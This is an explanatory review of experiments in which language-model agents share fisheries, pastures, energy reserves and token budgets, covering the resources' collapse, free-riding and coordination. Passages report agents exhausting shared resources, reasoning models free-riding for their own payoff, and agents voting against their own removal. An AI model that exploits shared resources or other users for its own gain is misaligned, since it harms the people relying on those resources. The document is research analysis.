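In one run, a GPT-4o-mini agent shared the lake with four DeepSeek-V3 agents. It caught 20 tons in the first month, while the others caught 10 each. One of them pointed this out and proposed a limit of 10 tons per person. The GPT-4o-mini agent replied that it had hoped to get ahead, but realised that the lake would not recover if everyone did the same. It agreed to take 10 if the others did too. Curvo and colleagues conclude that stronger models can lead weaker ones to cooperate.

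The reply reads like the original paper's account of universalization, but the agent gave it after the fact, to partners who had just complained. The agent had also received a specific number and a promise of restraint from the others. As with the hint, it is unclear whether the conversation corrected the agent's forecast, its expectations or its idea of what was allowed. Cooperative partners did not always help either. A group of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent never sustained the resource, although groups of only GPT-4-turbo agents had caught the full 120 tons per agent in the same study.

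Groups of three or more GPT-4o-mini agents usually fished out the lake before their first discussion. To avoid this, they had to limit their catch in the first month, when each agent had only the rules and its own expectations to go on.

#### Rewording the hint

Van Erven and colleagues varied the wording of the hint to find out what it does. They tried versions of universalization at different levels of abstraction, as well as a veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. Older models benefited a great deal from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied.

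Silverio found that the hint improves survival mainly because of the number in it, not the principle of universalization. The study also tried other kinds of social reasoning, and prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. This is strong evidence against the idea that the agents mostly needed to imagine everyone behaving as they did. It is weaker evidence against poor foresight in general, because a model that cannot calculate the sustainable catch needs exactly such a number. The newer models' success with implied limits fits this, since a model that can calculate the number has less need to be given it. But a number also gives the agents something to agree on and a rule to follow, and changing only the wording of the prompt doesn't separate these effects from help with the arithmetic.

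## Newer models under scarcity: when shared resources survive and when they collapse

Models released since the GovSim study usually sustain a shared resource when it is plentiful. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let groups of five agents write laws for the GovSim lake. While the lake was productive, every agent survived 12 rounds in all runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, and in 80% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested 11 models on another commons game. Ten scored 100%, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The best average score in GovSim in 2024 was 53%.

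GPT-4o-mini never failed in Borah's game but emptied the GovSim lake within a month when Curvo and colleagues tested it. The difference must come from the rules, so these figures can't be read as one rising series.

### Why the new scores are higher

In all three games, whatever the users leave of the shared resource doubles by the next round, up to a maximum, but the games differ in other important ways.

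| | GovSim fishery | Rehm's first regime | Borah's plain commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Full stock | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Most that one user can take | Everything | Everything, unless a law sets a limit | 30 |
| What a user gains from | Its catch | Its catch, of which it needs 7 a round to survive | Its catch, plus a quarter of whatever the group leaves |
| Discussion between rounds | Yes | Yes | No |
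| A run succeeds if | The lake lasts 12 months | The lake lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves | The pool lasts 12 months |

In Rehm's study, the agents that scored 100% could pass binding laws, such as a limit on catches. Rehm also ran groups that could talk but not pass laws, a setup closer to GovSim.

| Model | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% |
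| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% |

Across all eight models, the success rate rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. Each figure in the table comes from five runs, and the overall difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons.

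Haiku 4.5 improved the most with laws. Without them, its groups overfished in every round and lost the lake after 2.6 rounds on average. Users that overfish when free to do so and then vote for a limit behave as if they were selfish or distrustful, but they evidently care about later rounds. Suppose five users would otherwise split a full lake at once, for 20 units each, and a binding limit would give each of them 10 a round indefinitely. A user prefers the limit if its discount factor is above 0.5, but it would need a discount factor of 5/6 to hold back voluntarily. Better foresight could also explain some of the improvement, because writing a law makes the agents discuss the arithmetic, and a program tests each draft before the vote.

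The survival requirement probably helps preserve the lake too. In every run, GPT-5.4 Mini's groups caught 70% of the sustainable maximum of ten units per agent per round. The seven units they caught are exactly what each agent needs to live, so agents that take only what they need will preserve the lake without reasoning about the future. Without laws, Mistral Large 3's groups never overfished. The lake always lasted 12 rounds, so GovSim's survival rate would have been 100%, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were still alive at the end.

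Borah's game makes restraint easier by immediately rewarding users for what they leave in the pool, which GovSim does not do. Each month a user earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the four users together leave behind. If each takes $15 from a full pool, half remains, and each earns $5 + $15 = $20. The group would earn the most if no one ever took anything, and each user would then earn $30 a month.

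A small temptation to take more remains. A user that takes $30 while the others take $15 earns 21.25 this month instead of 20. Next month the pool holds only $90, and if all four then take $15, each earns 12.5. The user has gained 1.25 and lost 7.5, so it should hold back unless it values next month's earnings at less than a sixth of this month's. In the GovSim lake the threshold was five sixths. A model can therefore pass Borah's test while valuing the future much less than GovSim requires. It also needs to rely less on the other users' restraint, because no single user can empty the pool.

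The prompts in Borah's game also include the number of months remaining, and several models used this information. Groups of Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-4.1 and Gemini-3.1-Flash each earned $920 in total, which is what four users get by taking $15 for eleven months and $30 in the twelfth. They took less until the final month, when there was no later month to protect.

Collapse returned when Borah gave one agent more power. In this version, three agents choose first, and then a fourth, called the king, sees what they took and can take everything that is left. GPT-5's groups lasted 3.8 months on average, and GPT-4o-mini's lasted one month. In separate tests, GPT-4o-mini had chosen a sustainable amount in every problem, and all six models that Borah tested could calculate the next month's pool almost perfectly. The prompts may explain why agents could still exhaust the pool despite these abilities.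 They give a formula for "your payoff this month", for which taking everything is the best choice, and don't include an instruction to maximise payoff over the year. GPT-4o planned for the whole year without being told to. As king, it took about $15 a month until month 11 and then about $75 in month 12, writing that sustainability no longer mattered because this was the final month.

### A lake with no slack, and one that cannot feed five

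Rehm's two harder regimes start with the same full lake, but its capacity falls by up to 15 units a round until it settles at 65 in the second regime and 56 in the third. Success almost disappeared in both.

| Regime | Sustainable catch at the end | What five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Second | 32.5 | 35 | 5% | 5% |
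| Third | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

In the second regime, everyone can survive only if the agents save part of the large early catches for later. Half the lake's capacity, added up over 12 rounds, is 420 units, exactly what five agents need. Two groups of Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded without laws.

The groups that failed were much less greedy than those of the 2024 models. In Rehm's runs, a single agent took more than the whole group's sustainable catch in at most 1.08% of harvests. A lake can still collapse under smaller excesses, as it did in all ten of GPT-5.4 Mini's runs. Each run ended after exactly eight rounds, with a total catch of about 35 units a round. When the lake has shrunk to 65 units, the sustainable catch is 32.5. Taking 35 exceeds that by less than a tenth and leaves 30, which doubles to 60. The same catch reduces the lake to 50 and then to 30 over the next two rounds, so by the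 fourth round there is too little left to take 35 again.

It is unclear whether this counts as short-termism. By the time the lake had shrunk, an agent without savings could not cut its catch without starving. The agents made the real mistake earlier, when they could have saved, but to avoid it they needed to know that the lake's capacity would fall. Rehm's instructions for writing laws describe a lake that holds 100 tons and don't mention a decline. An agent that expected the lake to stay productive had no reason to save, however much it valued the later rounds.

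In the third regime, the lake renews 28 units a round, exactly enough to feed four agents. Without reserves from outside the lake, at least one member of a five-agent group must leave or starve however the group fishes, so the group's collapse is not evidence of short-termism.

The agents often recognized this. They drafted many laws to remove members, but when the ballot named who would be removed, only 2 of 118 such laws passed. Voting against them may have shortened the group's survival, but an agent might do so to protect itself or because it thinks expulsion is wrong, and neither reason means it failed to consider the future. When Rehm instead started the group with a shared treasury of 100 units, the success rate rose to 27.5%, and in most of the successful runs all five members were still present.

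One of Rehm's voting experiments comes closer to testing how agents treat delay. When the ballot did not name the victim, agents approved an immediate removal 15% of the time, but they approved nearly the same law 55% of the time if the removal would come later. People who discount the future also find distant harms easier to accept. However, the agents may have been discounting for uncertainty rather than time, because the later removal would happen only if the stock fell to 10 units and so might never happen. In the main simulations, groups enacted 66 laws of this delayed kind, and only 24 of them were in runs where anyone was later removed.

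Scarcity does not hurt agents in every simulation. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents use energy to do jobs that give them energy in return, and the researchers cut the number of jobs from 12 to 6 a round. The larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, but three small models lasted the whole run, and two of them did better in the cooperative version than they had with 12 jobs. A shorter list may have made the good jobs easier to spot. Rehm's lakes were fragile because each round's catch also reduced the next round's supply.

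### An energy reserve at the edge of renewal

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied this kind of scarcity in more detail in July 2026. Their agents are four electricity users that also produce power. Each has 7.25 kWh left over during the day and needs 10 kWh at night, including 3 kWh that it can switch off. Each agent can store the surplus in its own battery or give it to a shared reserve. An agent that stores everything is still 2.75 kWh short each night, so the four together need 11 kWh from the reserve. If the reserve runs out, they buy expensive power from the grid.

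The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts with 30 kWh. Each day it gains rS(1 − S/K), where S is the energy stored, K is the capacity and r is the renewal rate. The gain is largest when the reserve is half full and zero when it is full or empty. Biologists use the same formula for fish stocks, since a small stock produces few young and a crowded one has no room for more. Heavy use wears out the storage, which lowers K.

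The researchers kept demand at 11 kWh and varied r, so that demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the largest possible daily gain. At 1.2, the reserve can gain at most 9.17 kWh a day, 1.83 kWh less than demand. The agents could easily have shared this shortfall if each had switched off about half a kWh a night, a twentieth of its demand, or slightly more to allow for wear.

Every run lasted 24 rounds and used four copies of one model. The prompt told each agent to maintain its own "operational continuity for as long as the run lasts", but did not give the run's length. Agents could not communicate or see the others' withdrawals or any record of earlier rounds. Each of three models completed ten runs in each of six conditions, for a total of 180 runs. Four conditions used different levels of demand. A fifth gave the agents more reasoning effort at a demand ratio of 1.2, and the sixth kept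 that ratio but used a faster-renewing reserve and a higher demand of 16.2 kWh.

The main measure, the reserve gap, is the average shortfall below the half-full level. It is 0 if the reserve never ends a night below half full and 1 if the reserve is always empty.

| Model | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2, fast renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 |
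| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 |

The change is sharp. For each model, every run at 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0, although only the renewal rate differed. At 1.2, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. This first happened around round 20 for GPT, 17 for Gemini and 14 for Grok. At least 93% of the power that agents had to buy from the grid came in the second half of the run.

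Grok's agents seem to have followed a simple rule until the reserve ran out: store all surplus, switch nothing off and draw the rest of their demand from the reserve. Under the published equations, agents that follow this rule empty the reserve in round 14, with a gap of about 0.58. At 1.1, the gap is about 0.36. Both gaps almost exactly match Grok's. Once the reserve was empty, Grok's agents did switch off demand. They were 11 kWh short every night but bought only 28 kWh from the grid over a whole run at 1.2, so they must have covered most of the shortage with large cuts, which they could have avoided by making small ones from the start.

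### Selfish users who look further ahead

To find out whether the agents could have avoided the depletion, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how ideal decision-makers would use the same reserve in two cases. In the first, a planner picks a single policy for all four users to maximise their combined service. In the second, the users have open access, and each maximises only its own service, given what the others do. Both calculations discount later rounds and treat a kWh from the grid as twice as bad as a kWh of demand switched off.

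The planner kept the reserve at least half full in all four main conditions, even with a discount factor of 0.90, so the agents could have preserved it. The selfish users' success in doing so depended on their discount factor.

| Discount factor of selfish users | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2, fast renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |
| 0.91 | 0.211 | 0.440 | 0.045 |
| 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.326 | 0.003 |
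| 0.93 | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 0.94 and above | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 1.1 and 1.2, GPT's gaps lie between those of selfish users with discount factors of 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's between those for 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's close to those for 0.90. Selfish users with a discount factor of 0.95 keep the reserve healthy, so self-interest alone does not explain the depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behave like "impatient optimisers". They use the phrase to describe the path of the reserve and say they are not estimating a discount factor inside the model. Rehm has since cited the result as evidence that agents draw down a reserve like impatient optimisers rather than planners.

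Grok's results are as compatible with ignoring the future altogether as with discounting it by a tenth per round. Selfish users with a discount factor of 0.90 produce the same gaps as users who switch nothing off. An agent cannot draw more than its unmet demand, so a user with a discount factor of 0.5, or one that considers only tonight, would empty the reserve no faster.

The fast-renewal condition is a bigger problem for the phrase. Impatient users should find a fast-renewing reserve easier to preserve, and the calculated gap at a discount factor of 0.90 is only 0.193. The agents' gaps were between 0.630 and 0.717, their worst results in the study. To explain the GPT agents' results, the discount factor would have to be above 0.91 in the main conditions and below 0.90 in this one. No single discount factor fits GPT or Gemini, so a stable degree of impatience combined with correct planning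 does not explain their choices.

### What else could drain the reserve

The researchers' data can't distinguish between limited planning, partial understanding of renewal and failed coordination, but the prompt makes it quite likely that the agents misunderstood renewal. According to the prompt, more power flows in when the reserve has room, and none when it is full. The prompt leaves out that the inflow also shrinks as the reserve empties. In the 1.2 condition, a half-full reserve gains 9.2 kWh a day, and one with 10 kWh left gains about 5.1. An agent relying on the prompt would expect the emptier reserve to gain more.

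The agents saw each day's expected inflow but had no record of earlier days, so they could not notice it falling. They knew from the prompt that heavy use lowers the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but unlike the ideal users in the calculations, they didn't know the exact renewal rule. They also weren't told that grid power counted as twice as bad as switching off demand. A patient agent could have drained the reserve too if it had the wrong idea of how the reserve refills or a stronger dislike of switching off demand.

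Coordination also matters. At a discount factor of 0.90, the planner preserves the reserve but selfish users drain it, so agents with that much patience would have succeeded if they had cared equally about all four users. Pessimistic expectations could also have contributed, as they can in the lake. The calculation for selfish users gives one approximate equilibrium and does not rule out others, perhaps including one in which patient users drain the reserve because they expect everyone else to.

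The same pattern could arise because agents had no way of knowing that the runs would last 24 rounds. Such simulations often last 12 rounds, and in the 1.2 condition the reserve can meet everybody's full demand through round 13. If the run had ended there, switching nothing off would have been the best plan for the whole group, no matter how patient or unselfish its members were. An agent that believed each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another would expect about ten rounds and should act like one with a discount factor of 0.90. Selfish users with a factor of 0.94 preserve the reserve, and an agent would have to expect about 17 rounds to act like them.

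Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reply that the agents drained the reserve too early for this to be a rush before the end. That is a fair reply, but agents that expected a short run from the beginning would also have drained it early. The fast-renewal condition is stronger evidence against the hidden end date as an explanation, because selfish users who expected ten rounds would have left a gap of only 0.193 there. A fixed guess about the length of the run therefore fails for the same reason as a fixed discount factor. The hidden end date may have contributed to the depletion, but it cannot explain all the results unless the agents expected very short runs.

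To narrow down the cause, the researchers could tell agents in the prompt that the run lasts 24 rounds and how the inflow changes as the reserve empties. If an agent still switched nothing off, ignorance of these facts would not explain it. A run with a single agent and a proportionally smaller reserve would show how much of the problem comes from sharing.

Whatever its cause, the result is relevant to a safety proposal that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention. The proposal is to keep AI systems' planning horizons short so that the systems cannot pursue long schemes to earn reward in unintended ways.

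### More reasoning helps some models

At a ratio of 1.2, Gemini's reserve gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102 when the researchers raised the reasoning effort. Its agents apparently had enough information to do much better but had not used it at low effort. If they had understood the reserve and simply cared little about later rounds, extra reasoning should not have changed much. This is good evidence that poor planning, rather than low concern for the future, caused most of Gemini's depletion, though the extra reasoning could also have changed what the agents expected of each other.

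GPT's gap rose from 0.394 to 0.463, a difference that could easily be chance, and Grok's stayed at 0.58. The experiment does not identify the cause for these two models. They may have reasoned carefully from the prompt's incomplete description of renewal, expected a short run, or given later rounds little weight. Even Gemini's reserve fell below half full on average.

Rehm also found that extended reasoning had mixed effects in the regime that cannot feed five agents. It raised the overall success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano each went from 0% to 60%. But Qwen 3.5 Flash did much worse, and its runs lasted an average of 2.8 rounds instead of 10.4. Van Erven and colleagues had found that reasoning models were better at preserving the GovSim lake, but in some other games such models contribute less to the group.

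In Rehm's study, the share of proposed laws that passed rose from 24% to 62% with extended reasoning, and all eleven successful groups had used a law to reduce their membership. Reasoning helped these agents agree on such laws, which other groups had usually drafted and then voted down.

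## Experiments on reasoning about other agents

An agent that empties a lake because it expects the others to overfish may be misjudging them or responding sensibly to what they will do. Most of the experiments described so far can't distinguish these cases because they used self-play, in which the other agents are copies of the same model that share its expectation and so overfish too.

### Predicting a copy of yourself

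In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan and colleagues examined what happens when identical agents try to predict one another. Their test, DivvyBench, gives two copies of a model ten steps to collect eight coloured balls from a table. The agents choose at the same time and can't communicate. In the competitive version, two agents that reach for the same ball get nothing, so they have to split up. In the cooperative version, each ball is too heavy for one agent, so both must lift it together.

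Suppose each agent predicts its partner's choice and then makes the best reply. In the competitive version, an agent might expect its partner to take the red ball, which is first on the list, and so reach for the blue one. Its partner is a copy and does the same, so they collide over the blue ball. Both predictions are wrong because both agents acted on them. Thinking one step further doesn't help, because the copy does too. In the cooperative version, each agent expects the other to reach for red and does the same, so both predictions come true. Yuan and colleagues call this the symmetry trap. Identical agents make the same choice even when they need to choose differently, and anything that makes their choices differ also does so when they need to match.

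These experiments used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with thinking mode off. The model predicted its partner correctly more than 90% of the time in the cooperative version but only about 30% of the time in the competitive one, and seeing the partner's earlier choices did not help. Trying to predict was still useful in the competitive version, because even a wrong prediction can send two agents to different balls. Agents told to predict finished 73% of episodes, compared with 41% for agents that simply chose the most useful action. In the cooperative version, prediction lowered the completion rate from 97% to 87%.

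A more capable model would face the same limit. When two agents draw their choices from the same probabilities, they pick different balls out of eight at most 7/8 of the time, and they reach that maximum when every ball is equally likely. To clear the table in four steps, the fewest possible, they must pick different balls each time, with eight, six, four and then two left. Unless something distinguishes the agents, the probability of that is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

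As a solution, Yuan and colleagues propose a set of instructions, also called Theory of Scene. The instructions tell each agent to decide from the visible situation whether to meet its partner or divide the targets, work out a division that any agent could reach, and take the part that matches its public label. With the randomness in the model's output turned off, agents with identical descriptions finished under 1% of competitive episodes even with these instructions. When the prompts called one agent the leader and the other the follower, the pair finished all of them.

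### The lake without conversation

Yuan and colleagues also ran GovSim without the discussions between harvests. They labelled the five agents A0 to A4 and told each to maximise its harvest over the long run. The agents could see the current stock and everyone's past harvests. The table averages 150 games across the three scenarios. Survival here means the share of the 12 rounds that the resource lasted, so the figures are not comparable with GovSim's usual survival rate.

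| Added instructions | Share of rounds survived | Total gain, in units |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the single most useful action | 26.5% | 155 |
| Predict the others and respond | 32.2% | 207 |
| Read the scene, then predict the others and respond | 39.1% | 247 |
| Theory of Scene | 85.2% | 400 |

The lake experiment differs from the ball experiment because the agents don't need to act differently from one another. If all five take 10 units, the lake lasts. An agent that knew its partners were copies of itself could reason that they would take as much as it did, and so take only 10. The agents that predicted others' actions instead expected heavy harvesting and tried to harvest first. Their copies did the same, so the prediction came true.

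In the first round on the pasture, Yuan and colleagues found two different mistakes. Agents that looked only for the most useful action tended to ask for half of the pool, reasoning that the other half would grow back to full capacity, which is true only for a lone user. These agents had considered the next month but left out the other four users, although a request for 50 units out of 100 is easy to mistake for poor foresight. Agents that predicted what the others would do did allow for them, but expected heavy use and tried to pre-empt it.

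The reason the Theory of Scene instructions worked so well is less clear. Unlike the universalization hint, they don't give a sustainable amount, so the agents had to find it themselves. But they do tell agents to divide a shared resource, which suggests a fair share. They also say that agents who see the same scene and reason alike will arrive at the same division, which in effect assures each agent of what the others will do. The rise from 207 to 400 could come from better expectations, a norm of sharing, or both. The best of the other methods reached 342 by making agents reject any choice that depends on an arbitrary convention, so Theory of Scene's lead over the best alternative is smaller than its lead over prediction.

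Good expectations were also not enough to sustain the pasture. In longer runs, half of the groups with Theory of Scene instructions had lost it by round 12. These groups normally harvested almost exactly the sustainable half of the pool, but then in a single round they divided the whole pool by five and took nearly everything. GPT-4o-mini's agents had made the same mistake in the fishery when they took 20 tons each.

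Changing only what the agents believe about one another tests expectations more directly. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) kept GovSim's lake and payoffs the same but added statements to the prompts about how favourably the agents regard each other, how far they trust each other's statements, or how they respond to each other's proposals. They compared fully positive with fully negative relations in groups of three agents, for each of four models and three kinds of statement. Positive relations gave clearly better sustainability scores in ten of the 12 cases.

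Trust, the closest of the three to a belief about others, had a clear effect for all four models. Liking the other agents could also affect the results by making an agent care about their catch. However, positive statements did not reliably lead to better results than no statement, and GPT-4.1's groups of five scored about the same with or without them. The experiment therefore shows that hostile expectations can ruin a resource, but not that agents hold them by default.

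Expecting little cooperation may even be realistic when the other agents run on different models. Affonso also paired 16 models with one another, and most cooperated about as much as with their own copies, or less. An agent that has met only its own copies will therefore usually not get more cooperation from other models.

### Reasoning models that free-ride

If a model reasons more carefully about other agents, it may decide to exploit them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a public goods game in which seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among the group's members, including those who gave nothing.

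Before contributing, each agent chooses one of two groups. In one group, members can spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away. The other group has no rewards or punishments. The agents can't talk, and the prompts deliberately don't state a goal.

If all seven agents are in the same group, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that gave it, so that agent loses 0.77 tokens while the group gains 0.6. In any single round without sanctions, a selfish agent therefore does best by giving nothing, whatever the others do. But each agent would earn 12 more tokens per round if everyone gave everything than if nobody gave anything.

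| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The o1 and o3 models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, all contributed less than the four conventional models. Human players of a similar game averaged 18.3 tokens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it.

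The conclusion is reasonable, but the title is too strong for these results. At medium effort, o3-mini gave about 10 tokens every time and never free-rode. Its average contribution rose with more reasoning, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run. The two o1 models did most of the free-riding.

One of o1-mini's explanations helps to identify the cause. The model wrote that the others had been contributing about 10 tokens and that giving 0 would earn it the most. It expected the others to be fairly generous, so pessimism about them doesn't explain its choice. It had taken its own payoff as the goal, though the prompt never told it to. Llama-3.3-70B, given the same prompt, wrote about maximising the project's earnings as well as its own. Because the prompt stated no objective, there is no basis for calling either choice short-termist.

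The game also can't show much about foresight, because nothing carries over between rounds except the record of what everyone did. Each agent gets 20 new tokens however little the group contributed before, so there is no regrowth to predict. A fish left in the lake becomes two whatever the other users think, but a contribution in this game affects later rounds only if it changes what the other agents do. Without sanctions, a selfish agent recovers the 0.77 tokens it loses on an extra contribution only if the other six respond by giving about 3.4 more tokens between them in later rounds. An agent's contributions are therefore weak evidence of whether it thought ahead. It may give 20 tokens every time without considering the future, or give 0 because it considered the future and decided that nobody would respond.

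Newer reasoning models free-ride selectively. Reasoning seems to make them follow the payoffs and their partners' behaviour more closely, which leads to free-riding when free-riding pays. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 tended to give more weight to their partner's strategy than models without extended reasoning did. They also cooperated every time in a harmony game, where cooperating pays each player best. In Affonso's ten cooperation games, which include three public goods games and a commons dilemma, behaviour also differed greatly between developers and between generations of models.

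### Strategies written as code

Willis and colleagues specified the objective, which the public goods experiment had left open. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words, under either a selfish or a collective instruction, and then had the same model turn it into a program. They generated 512 programs for each combination of model, instruction and game, or 9,216 in total. Because programs take little compute to run, the researchers could put up to 256 of them in one group. Each player saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

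The programs played three games of 20 rounds each: a public goods game, a game in which the group avoided a disaster if at least half its members contributed, and a common-pool game. Only the common-pool game had a stock that changed. Each player could take at most an equal share of the stock, and a restrained player took half of that. A full stock recovered completely if everyone was restrained, but if everyone took a full share in the first round, nothing was left for the other 19.

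Changing only an adjective in the prompt, with the same rules and number of rounds, made a large difference to how often the models' programs cooperated. Across all the ways that opponents could behave in a short common-pool game with four players, GPT's programs cooperated 67% of the time under collective instructions and 15% under selfish ones. Claude's figures were 51% and 28%, and Gemini's were 33% and 12%. But an adjective is an imprecise way to set an objective. The researchers used four words for each attitude, and for all three models, the word "collective" itself produced programs in the common-pool game that were closer to the selfish set than to the other collective ones.

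Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users to see which programs would spread. Each user chose a model and an instruction for their assistant. After several games, each user compared earnings with another user, and the more the other user had earned, the more likely they were to copy that user's choice. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations, with welfare measured from 0% for the worst possible outcome to 100% for the best.

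| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective instructions, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective instructions, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Disaster threshold | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Larger groups did much worse in every game, and the rules of the common-pool game help explain why. As in the lake, the temptation to take more grows with the number of users. Suppose one player takes its full share in all 20 rounds while the others always hold back. In a group of four, it runs the stock down to less than half and earns only about 15% more than if it had held back too. In a group of 64, the stock barely falls and the player earns about 97% more.

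Common-pool welfare dropped from 91% to 15% because selection favoured programs that did well for themselves at the group's expense. The drop can't be due to less far-sighted programs, because the programs came from the same fixed sets in small and large groups. It also can't be due to users looking only at early earnings, because they compared earnings over complete games, and a program that made a quick gain but lost more later would have had a low total.

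Selfish instructions were not always harmful. In groups of four, about 41% of the common-pool users ended up with Gemini and a selfish instruction, and welfare was still 91%. Collective instructions were also not always enough to produce high welfare. A group of 64 that used only Gemini's collective programs achieved about half of the possible welfare. This could reflect poor planning, or programs that stop cooperating too readily when others do.

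### Groups that leave a resource idle

Groups can also waste a resource by using too little of it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one computing job each and four rounds to finish it. Each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. B could finish two jobs a round. A was down for the first two rounds and could then finish six a round, but the status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as unavailable.

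To use the extra capacity, an agent first had to try A. The researchers set up a history in which none had done so, and asked GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 what to do next. When the prompt did not mention that A could recover, neither model chose it in any of 1,152 decisions. Adding a 69-word description of how A's capacity could change raised the share choosing A to 58% for Luna and 99% for Haiku when the status report was more detailed, but almost no agent tried A when the report was compact. This failure does concern foresight, because the agents did not act as if an unavailable server might come back until they were told it could.

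The agents faced a different problem once a job had succeeded at A and they all knew it. Nine agents remained, with one round left. A could finish six jobs and B two, so the group could finish at most eight. Four of the five models sent all or nearly all their requests to A and finished about six jobs, leaving B unused or nearly so. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and finished only 4.9. If the nine agents had each chosen A with a probability of 0.74, they would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

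An agent that correctly expected the other eight to choose A should have chosen B, where its job was certain to succeed, over A, where its chance was only six in nine. But if all nine had reasoned this way, they would have crowded B instead. Ezaki and colleagues tested a remedy for this same symmetry problem by showing agents a number between 0 and 1, with no instructions for using it.

| Model | Jobs finished, no number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
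|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Over the whole experiment, agents saw the same numbers in both conditions that used them, and Sol sent almost the same share of requests to A in both. The improvement came from giving members of the same group different numbers, so it can't reflect a better understanding of the servers. Luna and Haiku made little or no use of the numbers. Impatience can't explain the waste in any of these models, because this was the final round, with no later period to neglect.

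### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

The simplest way to avoid misjudging other agents is to use a single agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a coordinator, which serves all users, with teams in which each user has their own agent. In the setting closest to a commons, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. The budget is too small for all their jobs, so the agents have to decide which ones matter most. The table gives the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible result.

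| Model | Coordinator | Team that can exchange messages | Team that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Greed does not seem to be the main reason for the gap. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Lower scores were also associated with late starts and with tokens spent on jobs that never finished. Starting jobs that the budget can't cover looks more like poor planning than greed. When Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead instructed to rank the jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, which suggests that no agent had been taking responsibility for the shared budget.

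In another setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and a single request from one user could change what the others got. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but it often ordered before the message reached its context, the text the model can currently read. When a check blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the check.

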